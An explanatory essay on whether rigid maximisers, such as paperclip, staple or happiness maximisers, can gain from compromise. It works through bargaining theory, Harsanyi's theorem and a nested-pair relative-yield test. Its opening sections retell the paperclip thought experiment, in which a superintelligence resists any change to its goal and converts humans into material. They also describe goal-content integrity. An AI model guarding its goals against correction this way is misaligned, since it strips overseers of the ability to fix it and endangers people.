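# Whether rigid goals such as maximising paperclips, staples or happiness can be compromised

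## Rigid goals and what a compromise between them would be

In writing on ethics and artificial agents, a maximiser is an agent that always prefers the action it expects to produce the most of the one thing it values, such as paperclips, staples or happiness. A compromise, in this debate, is an arrangement that two maximisers both accept while each keeps its own goal unchanged. Maximisers with different goals may need the same steel, energy or stars, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such agents could have any reason to deal with each other. The debate relies mostly on small imaginary cases with invented numbers. Some hold that the agents cannot gain from compromise, because every unit of resource that goes to one is lost to the other. Others answer that one product can sometimes serve both goals, that the agents can swap resources they value differently, or that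 an agreement at least spares them a fight.

### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known example of a maximiser is an AI that makes paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, first mentioned it on a mailing list, according to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gave an early published version. In it, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing the goal system of a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field. The machine's sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It bears people no malice,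 but they are made of matter that it could turn into paperclips.

Authors chose paperclips because the goal is dull. The AI Alignment Forum entry explains that nobody is likely to build such a machine and that paperclips carry little emotional load, whereas readers already have feelings about curing cancer or winning wars. Dull goals also helped Nick Bostrom (2012) defend what he named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. His other examples were counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the decimal places of pi indefinitely. He thought such goals would be easier to build into a machine than a human-like set of values.

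Many readers took the paperclip story to be about a machine that obeys a badly chosen instruction. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a machine whose internal processes settle on an arbitrary goal that nobody gave it, and the Forum entry now uses the term "squiggles". The origin of the goal makes no difference to bargaining. Paperclips are a useful example because they can be counted and hardly any reader cares about them, so if a deal with a paperclip maximiser looks attractive, sympathy for its goal is probably not the reason.

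### What makes a goal rigid

LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a related discussion site, gives the goal an exact form. The agent's utility is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If *n* paperclips ever exist and paperclip *i* lasts *tᵢ* seconds, the value of the whole history is

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Ten paperclips that last 100 seconds each are worth 1,000, the same as one paperclip that lasts 1,000 seconds. Only the number of paperclips and how long each one lasts count. The agent only has to compare the actions it has thought of and prefer the one from which it expects the highest total, so it doesn't need to be all-knowing.

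Under a rigid goal such as maximising paperclips, only one thing has value, each additional unit of it is equally valuable, and what anyone else wants carries no weight.

The dispute depends mostly on the equal value of every unit. A goal is linear if each further unit of resource is worth as much as the one before, without limit. An agent with a linear goal neither avoids risk nor seeks it, so it is indifferent between 50 tonnes of steel for certain and an even chance of 100 tonnes or nothing. Most human wants are different. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself. Once she has it, a second galaxy adds almost nothing, so she would much rather have a small share for certain than a gamble on everything. He also describes an agent with the opposite preference, who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows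 with the square of its size. If all the available matter is M, half of it is worth M²/4 to this agent and an even chance of all of it is worth M²/2, so the agent would rather gamble. Tomasik suspects that such agents are rare.

An agent can give no weight to what others want and still deal with them. A paperclip maximiser facing a powerful staple maximiser has to take the other's goal into account, as it would the price of steel. Tomasik makes the same point about people, arguing that the case for compromise does not require anyone to care, even privately, about what the other faction wants.

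### Happiness as a goal of the same form

The goal of maximising happiness has the same structure as the goal of maximising paperclips. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, says that classical utilitarianism adds two claims to the general utilitarian idea of improving everyone's well-being as much as possible. These are hedonism, the view that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, and the total view, on which a population with a greater sum of well-being is better. *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, a philosophical paper, writes the total utilitarian's value function as V(D) = Σ V(x), the sum of the values of all the members x of a distribution D. It adds that this formula is underspecified, because it specifies addition but not the kind of value being added. Replacing well-being with paperclip-seconds gives the LessWrong definition of a paperclip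 maximiser.

In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that a paperclip maximiser looks a lot like a total utilitarian, since each aims to fill the universe with one optimal pattern. The utilitarian's pattern is "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human bodies are a poor use of atoms for producing either pleasure or paperclips, so a strict utilitarian with enough power would also replace them.

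A happiness maximiser counts the happiness of the agent it is bargaining with, if that agent can feel any, while a paperclip maximiser counts nothing about the agent. But the happiness maximiser doesn't value satisfying wants in itself, so a staple maker's wish for staples matters to it only so far as staples make somebody happy. If the staple maker feels nothing, the happiness maximiser gives it no more weight than a paperclip maximiser would.

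Carlsmith thinks the likeness ends with what he calls niceness, a direct responsiveness to the preferences of others. If aliens do not want to die, a nice agent treats that in itself as a reason not to kill them. He thinks human ethics contains a good deal of niceness, and he illustrates it with a sect of humans who like paperclips. They obey the law, cooperate with their neighbours and spend their own money filling their garages with boxes of paperclips. If the sect grew rich honestly and came to control most of the future's resources, Carlsmith would consider the loss of nearly all reachable galaxies to paperclips a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from killing everyone and taking their things. By the definition above, the sect's members are not maximisers, because they hold to a restraint that leaves them with fewer paperclips. Nor is a utilitarian who also respects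 promises and property for their own sake. The parallel with paperclips applies to utilitarian theory by itself, and someone who accepts the theory among other commitments may be much easier to deal with.

### Changing the goal and changing the product

Having a rigid goal does not necessarily make an agent unable to compromise. The word "rigid" can suggest that it does, but that inference confuses two kinds of change.

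An agent has good reason to protect its goal. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if an agent's top goal is X, and it expects that changing itself to want Y would make X less likely, then it will not rationally make the change, because it judges its options by the goal it has now. His 2012 paper calls this tendency goal-content integrity and restricts it to final goals. An intelligent agent's intermediate aims change all the time as it learns. For example, a paperclip maximiser that discovers a better alloy will scrap its old factory, but its final goal will still be to maximise paperclips.

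A compromise requires a maximiser to change what it does, but not how it ranks outcomes. A paperclip maximiser can agree to hand over half its steel, or to switch to a design that also suits another agent, because the agreement does at least as well by its existing ranking as refusing would. Showing that a maximiser will never come to value staples therefore doesn't establish whether it will ever help to produce them.

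The two kinds of change overlap in one of the situations Bostrom lists where an agent might deliberately alter its final goals. An agent might miss out on a good bargain because its partners cannot trust it to deliver. It could then adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a new final goal and let the partners verify the change. A paperclip maximiser that did this would be adding something to its goal for the sake of paperclips. The addition solves a problem of enforcement by making a promise credible, but it has no bearing on whether there was anything worth promising, and courts or other outside means of enforcement could also make the promise credible.

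### Existence, acceptance and gain

Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser are equally strong and both want the same 100 tonnes of steel. They can race for it, with the winner taking everything, and the race uses up no resources. The question of whether they could compromise has at least three meanings, and the answers differ.

One may be asking whether an intermediate outcome exists. It plainly does, since steel is divisible and each agent could have 50 tonnes.

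The question may instead be whether both agents would accept that outcome. This depends on what each expects to get if they reach no agreement, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. With even odds in the race, each expects 50 tonnes on average. The split gives each the same amount, so neither has a reason to refuse it or to seek it, and a small loss from negotiating would be enough to put them off.

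The remaining meaning is whether both agents would strictly gain, with each getting more of what it values than the fallback gives it. They would not gain from a plain split, as Tomasik grants in a footnote about these same two agents.

Much of the misunderstanding comes from switching between these meanings. Saying that the maximisers "could just share" establishes that a middle option exists. It may well be true that they have nothing to gain from a plain split, but it does not follow that they would reject it.

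A graph can show the difference between acceptance and gain. The horizontal axis shows how well the paperclip maximiser does, as a percentage of what it would get if it controlled everything, and the vertical axis shows the same for the staple maximiser. The frontier is the set of outcomes in which one agent can get more only if the other gets less. If any steel given to one is taken from the other, the frontier is a straight line from 100 on one axis to 100 on the other, and the two scores always add up to 100. The fallback, at 50 and 50, lies on this line. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and no such change is possible from a point on the frontier.

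The frontier can also bow outward, as in the curve y = 100 − x²/100, which Tomasik uses for illustration. Where one agent scores 50 on this curve, the other scores 75, so the second could gain 25 points over the fallback without the first losing any. They could also share the gain and score about 62 each. Every point on the curve where both score at least 50 is at least as good for both as racing.

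The fallback depends on the balance of power. If one side has only a 20 per cent chance of winning, the fallback is 20 and 80, which is still on the straight line and inside the curve. To choose among the better points, Tomasik uses the mathematician John Nash's rule of taking the point where the product of the two sides' gains is largest. He arrives at roughly 34 and 88, a gain of 14 for the weaker side and 8 for the stronger.

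The agents' values can make a frontier bow outward even when the physical trade-off in steel is one for one. If each agent's satisfaction grew with the square root of its share of the steel, half the steel would give each about 71 per cent of full satisfaction, compared with 50 per cent on average from an even gamble for all of it. Linear goals rule this cause out. Two maximisers can therefore gain from compromise only if the frontier bends because of what can be made from which materials, or if fighting would destroy something and so put the fallback inside the line.

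### Two answers

Tomasik, who writes as someone trying to reduce suffering, is generally optimistic about compromise. He expects the frontier of possible outcomes to bow outward whenever two sets of values are not complete opposites. In his main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. If each side has an even chance of winning total control, each expects a value of 50 from fighting for it. The welfarists might instead remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals and keep some of every species, starting with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals do not depend on. Each side would then get about 60 for certain. Both sides have diminishing returns, which makes compromise easier for them than for two maximisers. But Tomasik is also optimistic about agents without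 diminishing returns, because they may still need different resources.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more doubtful about linear goals. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, they see potentially enormous gains from trade between many moral views. For example, a majority with common-sense values could take the Milky Way while a minority of total utilitarians took all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it hoped for. But they think mutual gains are "especially unlikely" where the prevailing views are linear in resources and do not discount the future, which means that they value a good equally whenever it exists. They allow that gains remain possible in principle through hybrid goods, which two different goals both count as valuable. Their doubt is about how often two linear goals can gain from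 compromise, so a single good example would not refute it.

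## Splitting metal between paperclips and staples

MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubt about linear goals is easiest to test on a case where nothing helps the two sides compromise. Tomasik imagines a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser that both want to control all the space reachable from Earth. The paperclip maximiser has twice as much power, which he measures by the chance of winning, so the odds are 2 to 1 in its favour. To keep the numbers small, suppose that the prize is 300 kg of metal and that each kilogram makes one paperclip or one staple. No object counts as both, and the contest uses up no metal.

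In a contest for the metal, the paperclip maximiser has a two-thirds chance of making 300 paperclips and otherwise makes none, so it expects 200. The staple maximiser has a one-third chance of making 300 staples, so it expects 100. Splitting the metal peacefully 2 to 1 also gives 200 paperclips and 100 staples, so both agents are indifferent between the split and the contest, as Tomasik concedes in his fifth footnote.

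A more elaborate deal, such as one that involved drawing lots, would not help, because the total number of paperclips and staples can't exceed 300. If a deal raised the paperclip maximiser's expected number of paperclips to 201, the staple maximiser could expect at most 99 staples and would refuse.

The same arithmetic works at any odds. If the paperclip maximiser wins with probability *p*, the only split that both accept gives it 300*p* kilograms and leaves the rest for staples. Tomasik puts the general point as an equation for risk-neutral factions:

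p × utility(resources if win) = utility(p × resources if win)

For the purposes of analysis, each side might as well already own a miniature universe, *p* times the size of the real one.

An agent with a linear goal would not give up even a gram of metal for certainty, though many people will still feel that the split must be better because the race always leaves one side with nothing. If drawing up the agreement used 3 kg of metal, at least one of the two agents would do better to race.

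### Adding the two goals as vectors

Tomasik uses the case to try out a more general way of finding compromises. He treats each thing that somebody might value as a dimension, and a set of values as a vector of weights on those dimensions. With the dimensions happiness, knowledge, complexity and paperclips, a hedonistic utilitarian has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), and someone who cares about the first three might have (0.94, 0.19, 0.28, 0). To evaluate a change, one multiplies the change in each dimension by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose a change brings two more units of happiness, one less of knowledge, one more of complexity and four more paperclips, which neither person values. It is worth 2 to the utilitarian and 1.88 − 0.19 + 0.28 = 1.97 to the other person.

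Adrian Hutter suggested to Tomasik that the length of a vector could represent the number of people who hold those values. Tomasik adds that it could represent their power instead, and asks whether the sum of the vectors would then be a natural compromise. For the two maximisers the sum is

2 × (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1)

He reads this as two-thirds of the resources for paperclips and one-third for staples, which agrees with the odds.

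The agreement depends on reading (2, 1) as a recipe for dividing metal. Elsewhere in the scheme a vector is a set of weights for valuing outcomes, and on that reading (2, 1) describes an agent that values a paperclip at 2 and a staple at 1. Such an agent would make only paperclips, since each kilogram it moved to staples would lose 2 and gain 1. Here are the values of four splits under three sets of weights:

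| Paperclips | Staples | 2 × paperclips + staples | Paperclips + staples | Paperclips + 2 × staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| 200 | 100 | 500 | 300 | 400 |
| 150 | 150 | 450 | 300 | 450 |
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 600 |

The staple maximiser expects 100 staples from the contest, so it would never hand its share of the metal to an agent that gives paperclips a weight of 2 and staples a weight of 1, because that agent would make no staples. An agent with equal weights would value every split the same, so it would be as willing to make 300 paperclips or 300 staples as 200 paperclips and 100 staples.

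The difficulty comes from the straight frontier. A weighted sum is highest at one end of a straight line unless the weights exactly match the slope, in which case every point is a maximum. Here the matching weights are equal, so raising the weight on paperclips from 1 to 1.01 sends all the metal to paperclips. The matching weights depend on how much metal each item needs, not on the staple maximiser's power. Its power can affect the outcome only later, when somebody chooses among the tied splits.

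Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, found a similar problem with a paperclip AI and a staple AI that are considering merging into one AI with a combined utility function. Their utilities are not linear in the number of items. Each AI scores 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise, so an equal division satisfies neither. If the merged AI simply added the two scores, it would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, however slightly. The AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both might accept an even chance for each goal, but an agent that maximises expected utility never ranks a lottery between two outcomes above both of the outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only if the merged AI were "irrational".

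The metal case is easier because physically splitting the metal at least ties with the other options. In both cases, the agents could also draw lots and then build a machine that serves only the winner's goal, but the loser would then have a strong incentive to back out.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Although weighted sums behave awkwardly here, there is a usual reason for wanting a joint agent to maximise one, which is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He offered it as support for the utilitarian practice of adding up well-being, but the mathematics applies to any single ranking meant to respect several others.

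Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three conditions. First, each individual ranks gambles by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Second, the joint ranking also orders gambles by expected utility. Third, if every individual finds one gamble at least as good as another, the joint ranking places it at least as high, and strictly higher if some individual finds it strictly better. Together, these conditions imply that the joint ranking orders gambles by a sum of the individuals' utilities, given suitable units for each.

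Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the sum with two people and some fruit, and their argument carries over to metal. Compare two gambles:

- an even chance of 200 paperclips together with 100 staples, or of nothing at all
- an even chance of 200 paperclips alone, or of 100 staples alone

In both gambles the paperclip maximiser has an even chance of 200 paperclips, and the staple maximiser has an even chance of 100 staples. Neither of them prefers one gamble to the other, so the joint ranking must treat the two as equally good. If V is joint value and nothing at all is worth zero, then

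½V(200, 100) = ½V(200, 0) + ½V(0, 100)

A package of paperclips and staples is therefore worth the value of the paperclips plus the value of the staples, with no bonus for having some of each. The joint ranking must also agree with each maximiser when only that maximiser's item is at stake, so the value of any outcome is a constant times the number of paperclips plus another constant times the number of staples. Such a joint agent has no reason to balance the two goals, because neither maximiser cares about balance.

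The theorem doesn't determine the size of the constants or how to choose among ties, and the maximisers would need to settle both. As Greaves explains, an individual's preferences determine a utility scale only up to a change of unit and zero point. The staple maximiser's preferences are the same whether one counts staples singly or in boxes of a hundred, so they can't establish how many staples are worth one paperclip. Even if the parties agree on equal weights per item, a split of 200 and 100 ties with one of 300 and nothing, and the theorem gives them no reason to pick the first over the second.

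Multiplying the scores would produce a definite answer. *Total utilitarianism is fine*, a forum post, notes that a geometric rule like this can select any point on a straight frontier. If paperclips count twice because their maker is twice as strong, the rule is to maximise paperclips × paperclips × staples, and the best split of 300 kg of metal is 200 kg for paperclips and 100 kg for staples. But this rule breaks Harsanyi's third condition. Both maximisers are indifferent between that split and a lottery for all the metal with 2 to 1 odds in favour of paperclips. The rule ranks the split far above the lottery, because it scores any outcome that lacks either item as zero. A joint agent that followed it would therefore be averse to risk, although neither maximiser is.

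*Total utilitarianism is fine* defends the plain sum for this reason, and calls it silly to complain that the sum can recommend only giving everything to one side, giving everything to the other, or "whatever". The post says a balanced split seems fairer to us because real people have diminishing returns. That seems right about linear maximisers, but it doesn't protect the weaker one, since a joint agent indifferent between all splits might make no staples. The staple maximiser would need a contract that specifies the 100 kg. Harsanyi's theorem allows such a contract, and the number in it would have to come from each side's odds of winning the contest.

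### Assumptions behind the zero

In the metal case, there is a split that both maximisers can accept, but neither strictly gains from it. This result depends on five assumptions: one interchangeable resource, linear goals, no shared product, a contest that uses up no resources, and agreement on the odds of winning. It therefore does not rule out gains for linear goals in other cases.

If the goals had diminishing returns, a guaranteed share of the metal would be better than a gamble with the same expected share. If a staple could hold paperclips, as Tomasik later supposes, some metal could serve both goals. And if the contest destroyed metal, an agreement could save it for the two sides to share.

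Interchangeability fails when the two goals need different materials, and it can also fail with a single metal if nobody knows in advance how much each kilogram will yield. Suppose there is an even chance that each kilogram will make either 1.1 paperclips or 1 staple, and an even chance that it will make either 1 paperclip or 1.1 staples. If the agents race before they find out, they expect 210 paperclips and 105 staples. They could instead agree to use all the metal for paperclips if a kilogram makes more paperclips than staples, and otherwise to use 90 kg for paperclips and 210 kg for staples. The paperclip maximiser would then make 330 or 90 paperclips, which still averages 210. The staple maximiser would make 0 or 231 staples, an average of 115.5, which is 10.5 more than it expects from racing. Linear agents are well suited to such deals because they don't mind the risk.

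Because metal is the only resource, the two maximisers also have nothing else to trade. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, another forum post, describes Alice and Bob dividing a pile of tokens that Bob can exchange for far more money than Alice can. They do best if Bob takes all the tokens and pays Alice from the proceeds, which works because both value money. The maximisers have no money, and transferring metal only moves them along the same straight line.

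The two maximisers may disagree about the odds, and their estimates of their own chances can add up to more or less than 100 per cent. If the paperclip maximiser puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent and the staple maximiser puts its own at 40 per cent, they will insist on 240 kg and 120 kg. Only 300 kg is available, so no split is acceptable to both and they prefer to race. If they put their chances at 60 and 30 per cent, they will settle for 180 kg and 90 kg, leaving 30 kg that both regard as a gain. Tomasik lists such disagreement among the possible reasons why animals fight when they could divide the prize.

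Disagreement about other facts can also create apparent gains. Suppose the paperclip maximiser is 90 per cent sure that a test will find nickel in the metal, and the staple maximiser thinks the chance is 50 per cent. They could agree that all the metal goes to paperclips if the test finds nickel and to staples otherwise. The paperclip maximiser expects 270 paperclips and the staple maximiser expects 150 staples, so both think they have improved on the contest. They can't both be right, because under any single estimate of the odds, the expected numbers of paperclips and staples still add up to 300.

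Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that when two parties with different beliefs build one machine to act for both, a fixed weighted sum is generally not the best they can do. The best machine judges each side's prospects by that side's own beliefs. Over time it gives more weight to the side whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed, as if the two sides had bet their influence on being right. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) recovers the fixed weights of Harsanyi's formula as the special case in which both sides have the same beliefs.

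Averaging the beliefs instead can make a merger unattractive. In a second example from Dai, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents each values at 3. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which each AI could otherwise spend on something it values at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 from trying its own. A merged AI with averaged beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, so it would expect only 1.35 from trying one and would leave the safe shut. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

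Tomasik expects very rational agents to have little trouble with factual disagreements, since each should treat the other's belief as evidence. Maximisers that reasoned this way would come to agree on the odds, and the apparent gains would disappear.

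## Making green staples, or staples that hold paperclips

The two maximisers had nothing to gain from splitting their metal, partly because no object counted as both a paperclip and a staple. Other goals are easier to combine. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote a series of forum posts about trade between agents with different goals, describes as ideal a trade in which one agent likes staples and another likes green objects, so they make green staples. Each agent gives up almost nothing by meeting the other's requirement.

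The agents in Armstrong's series never meet. They trade "acausally", which means that each works out what the other is likely to do and carries out its side of a bargain based only on that reasoning. The opening post, *Acausal trade*, assumes that a maximiser has no responsibility to increase what another maximiser wants unless it gets something in return, so each agent trades only for its own benefit. The example works at least as well for agents that can talk and sign a contract.

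### Independent goals

Armstrong calls such goals "independent", meaning that increasing one barely reduces the other. On a graph of what each agent gets, the frontier for two independent goals nearly reaches the top right corner, so both agents can get almost everything they could have had alone.

Independence between goals is not transitive. A staple can be entirely green or entirely blue, but not both, and painting an object half in each colour gives each colour lover only half of what it wanted. A staple maker could therefore strike a very good bargain with either colour lover, but this would not reconcile the two with each other. Armstrong thinks there may still be families of mutually independent goals that agents could pursue together, since a staple can be green, magnetised and engraved with the digits of pi.

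He also finds goals that count totals particularly easy to trade with, because the partner only has to create more of the desired object. A goal that counts an average is much harder to serve, since an extra copy that falls below the average lowers it. In this respect the paperclip maximiser is easy to trade with, because it values any additional paperclip, wherever it is and whoever made it, although MacAskill and Moorhouse consider its linear goal unpromising for trade.

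### A test for linear goals

Most pairs of goals fall somewhere between green staples and the plain metal case. How much two linear goals must overlap before both agents can gain depends on the relative yields of designs. A design's relative yield of paperclips, *r*, is the number of paperclips it gives per kilogram, divided by the most that any design gives. Its relative yield of staples, *s*, is defined in the same way. An ordinary paperclip of the best design has *r* = 1 and *s* = 0, and an ordinary staple has *r* = 0 and *s* = 1.

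Suppose that metal is the only scarce resource, that twice the metal makes twice as many items, and that the contest uses up no metal. Suppose also that whoever wins makes nothing the loser wants. Then joint production can benefit both agents if and only if some design satisfies

r + s > 1

An agent's score is the fraction it gets of what it would have if all the metal went to its own good. A deal can help one agent without hurting the other only if there is a design that would give them scores adding up to more than 1 if all the metal went to it. Without such a design, dividing the metal among several designs can't bring the total above 1, because the total is an average of the designs' totals. Drawing lots between plans can't either, for the same reason. The race gives the agents expected scores equal to their chances of winning, which add up to 1, so any deal that raises one agent above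 its expected score must leave the other below.

Now suppose that a design with *r* + *s* greater than 1 does exist. Neither yield can exceed 1, so both must be above zero. Under the plain split, each agent owns metal in proportion to its odds and does as well as it would expect to do in the race. Suppose they then pool one kilogram for the joint design, with the paperclip maker contributing *r*/(*r* + *s*) kilograms and the staple maker *s*/(*r* + *s*) kilograms. The pooled kilogram makes as many paperclips as *r* kilograms of the best paperclip design, and as many staples as *s* kilograms of the best staple design. Each agent gets back the equivalent of its contribution multiplied by *r* + *s*, so both gain.

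The test doesn't include the agents' odds of winning. As long as each has some chance, their relative strength affects how they divide any gain from compromise, but not whether there is one.

Green staples are a good compromise if the colour lover counts kilograms of green material. If colouring takes 1 per cent of the material, a kilogram gives 99 per cent of the staples it could have given and all of the green, for a sum of 1.99. But the colour lover might count green objects instead, and a kilogram could make a million of something like a green grain weighing a milligram. One green staple would then be worth almost nothing to the colour lover. The sum would fall to about 0.99, and the agents would do better to split the material, which gives a sum of 1. Armstrong's example is therefore ideal only if the colour lover doesn't care what size its objects are.

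Tomasik supposes a less convenient case, in which staples can be designed so that paperclips fit inside them. Fitting inside is not enough by itself, because it saves space, whereas these agents are short of metal. Suppose that a staple weighs 1 kg and a paperclip weighs 0.2 kg, whether or not it is inside a staple. The nested pair weighs 1.2 kg, so a kilogram of metal yields five-sixths of the staples it could have yielded, but only one-sixth of the paperclips. These fractions sum to exactly 1, as they would if the agents divided the metal and made staples and paperclips separately.

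Nesting saves metal only if some of the metal is part of both objects. For example, the same length of wire might form the back of the staple and the outer loop of the paperclip. Suppose a separate paperclip and a separate staple each need 1 kg, while a nested pair needs 1.2 kg. Both relative yields are then 1/1.2, or about 0.83, and they add up to 1.67. The pair would pass the test at any weight below 2 kg. Discovering a lighter separate paperclip would reduce the sum, because the nested design would be compared with a higher yield.

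### Factories and fields

Economists have a name for savings of this kind. An economics textbook from Macmillan says that a producer has economies of scope when making two goods together costs less than making each separately:

TC(Q₁, Q₂) < TC(Q₁, 0) + TC(0, Q₂)

Here TC is total cost, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the quantities of the two goods. If cost is measured in kilograms of metal, a nested pair uses 1.2 kg and the separate items use 2 kg. The saving of 0.8 kg is 67 per cent of the joint cost, which equals the amount by which the sum of the relative yields, *r* + *s*, exceeds 1. They are equal because it would take *r* + *s* kilograms to produce separately what one kilogram of the joint design produces.

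One of the textbook's examples is a cereal company that uses mostly the bran of the wheat kernel for one product and the rest for another. Another is oil refining, where a refiner can't physically produce petrol alone because crude oil is a mixture of many hydrocarbons.

The refinery example shows why the test had to assume that the winner makes nothing the loser wants. Suppose a petrol maximiser and a kerosene maximiser have even odds of winning all the crude oil. The best process for petrol also gives half the maximum amount of kerosene, and vice versa, so each process has relative yields that add up to 1.5. Yet each agent already expects 75 per cent of its maximum from racing, because it gets everything if it wins and half if it loses. Running each process on half the oil also gives both of them 75 per cent. If there is no third process, they get the whole benefit of the overlap between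 their goals without any agreement.

Joint production can save resources even when no input serves two purposes. Chavas and Kim, in *Measurement and Sources of Economies of Scope*, divide the savings from joint production into four parts, including complementarity between the goods and economies of scale. The metal example has no economies of scale, since the thousandth paperclip takes as much metal as the first.

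Agronomists use the same sum as the relative-yield test when they study intercropping, the practice of growing two or more species in one field. As van der Werf, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Performance of Crop Species Mixtures and Pure Stands*, explain, the land equivalent ratio adds up each crop's yield in the mixture divided by its yield when grown alone. In their example, a hectare of maize alone gives 12 tonnes and a hectare of soybean alone gives 3. A mixed hectare gives 9 tonnes of maize and 1.5 of soybean, so the ratio is

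9/12 + 1.5/3 = 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25

Growing the same harvest in separate fields would take 1.25 hectares, so the mixture saves a fifth of the land. By the same calculation, nested pairs save 40 per cent of the metal. In the meta-analyses that van der Werf and colleagues review, the averages range from 1.16 for mixtures without maize to 1.32 for maize with soybean.

INRAE's *Using intercropping systems for sustainable global agricultural production* (2023), a notice from the French agricultural research institute, announced a later meta-analysis of 226 field experiments. The data set, *The productive performance of intercropping*, holds 934 records from 132 publications. According to Food Manufacturing's *'Intercropping' Enables More Productivity on Less Land*, mixtures needed 19 per cent less land, a ratio of about 1.23, but gave about 4 per cent less grain than the more productive crop grown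 alone. Someone who valued all grain equally would therefore do better on average to sow the more productive crop everywhere. The mixture is better only if one crop can't substitute for the other, just as staples can't substitute for paperclips for the two maximisers.

Crop mixtures succeed when the species compete with each other less than plants of a single species would. CIRAD's *Intercropping offers hope for global food security* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 4,195 observations from 334 studies in 60 countries, in which the main factors were planting density, staggered growing periods and differences in height. A tall crop and a short one use the same sunlight differently, somewhat as a paperclip and a staple might use the same wire differently.

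The crop analogy is limited because the farmer wants both harvests, or the money they bring, so nobody has to bargain. A high ratio therefore doesn't show whether rival owners would agree to plant the mixture. Agronomists also presumably test combinations they expect to do well, so their averages are a poor guide to how often two arbitrary goals overlap.

The comparison with single crops can mislead too. Van der Werf and colleagues warn that the ratio comes out too high if researchers sow the single crops too thinly to reach their full yield. Estimates differ even for one pair of crops. *Enhancing production efficiency through optimizing plant density in maize–soybean strip intercropping* reports ratios of 1.30 and 1.32 from its two seasons, and cites an average of 1.6 for the same system across China. Maximisers face a stricter standard than farmers, because each would compare a joint design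 with the best separate design anyone could find.

### Dividing the gain from nested pairs

In the example with 300 kg of metal, the agents expect 200 paperclips and 100 staples from racing. If they use all the metal for nested pairs at 1.2 kg each, they make 250 pairs, which is 50 more paperclips and 150 more staples than they expect from racing.

The agents could also make some nested pairs and use the remaining metal for separate items. Starting from 250 pairs, making one more paperclip means making five fewer staples, and vice versa. The efficient deals that both would accept run from 200 paperclips and 260 staples to 280 paperclips and 100 staples. Tomasik points out that any such deal is stable, because once one side has made its demand, the other can only take less or ask for more and ruin the compromise. The agents need a rule for choosing among these deals, and bargaining theory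 offers two well-known ones.

| Deal | Nested pairs | Separate items | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the staple maker | 200 | 60 staples | 200 | 260 |
| Nash solution | 250 | none | 250 | 250 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 214 | 43 paperclips | 257 | 214 |
| Best for the paperclip maker | 100 | 180 paperclips | 280 | 100 |

The Nash solution, which Tomasik applied to his curved frontier, is the outcome with the largest product of the two agents' gains. Using all the metal for nested pairs gives 50 × 150 = 7,500. Making one more paperclip and five fewer staples gives 51 × 145 = 7,395, and making one more staple and five fewer paperclips gives 45 × 151 = 6,795, so the agents should make only nested pairs.

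Multiplying gains may look arbitrary, but Nash derived the rule from four conditions. The economist Barry Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, lists them:

- No other deal is better for one side and at least as good for the other.
- Changing the units in which one measures a side's utility does not change the deal.
- If the possible gains look the same from both sides, both sides gain equally.
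- If the parties would choose a deal from a larger set of options, they still choose it when some of the other options disappear.

The metal example shows how these conditions lead to the answer. Imagine a better technology that would let the agents gain up to 100 paperclips, or up to 300 staples, or any mixture at a rate of three staples per paperclip. If we count staples in threes, the two sides' positions are identical, so each should get half of its maximum gain, which is 50 paperclips and 150 staples. Nested pairs also allow this deal, and every other deal they allow would be available under the imaginary technology. By the last condition, removing the imaginary technology's extra options therefore doesn't change the answer.

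The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead depends on the most each side could gain while the other still accepted, which is 80 paperclips for the paperclip maker and 160 staples for the staple maker. If they make only nested pairs, the paperclip maker gets 63 per cent of its greatest possible gain and the staple maker gets 94 per cent. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both the same percentage, and the highest one possible. Here it is five-sevenths, or about 71 per cent, which gives 257 paperclips and 214 staples. Nash's fourth condition rules out this kind of adjustment, because the adjustment depends on the possibility of getting 280 paperclips, an option that nobody chose.

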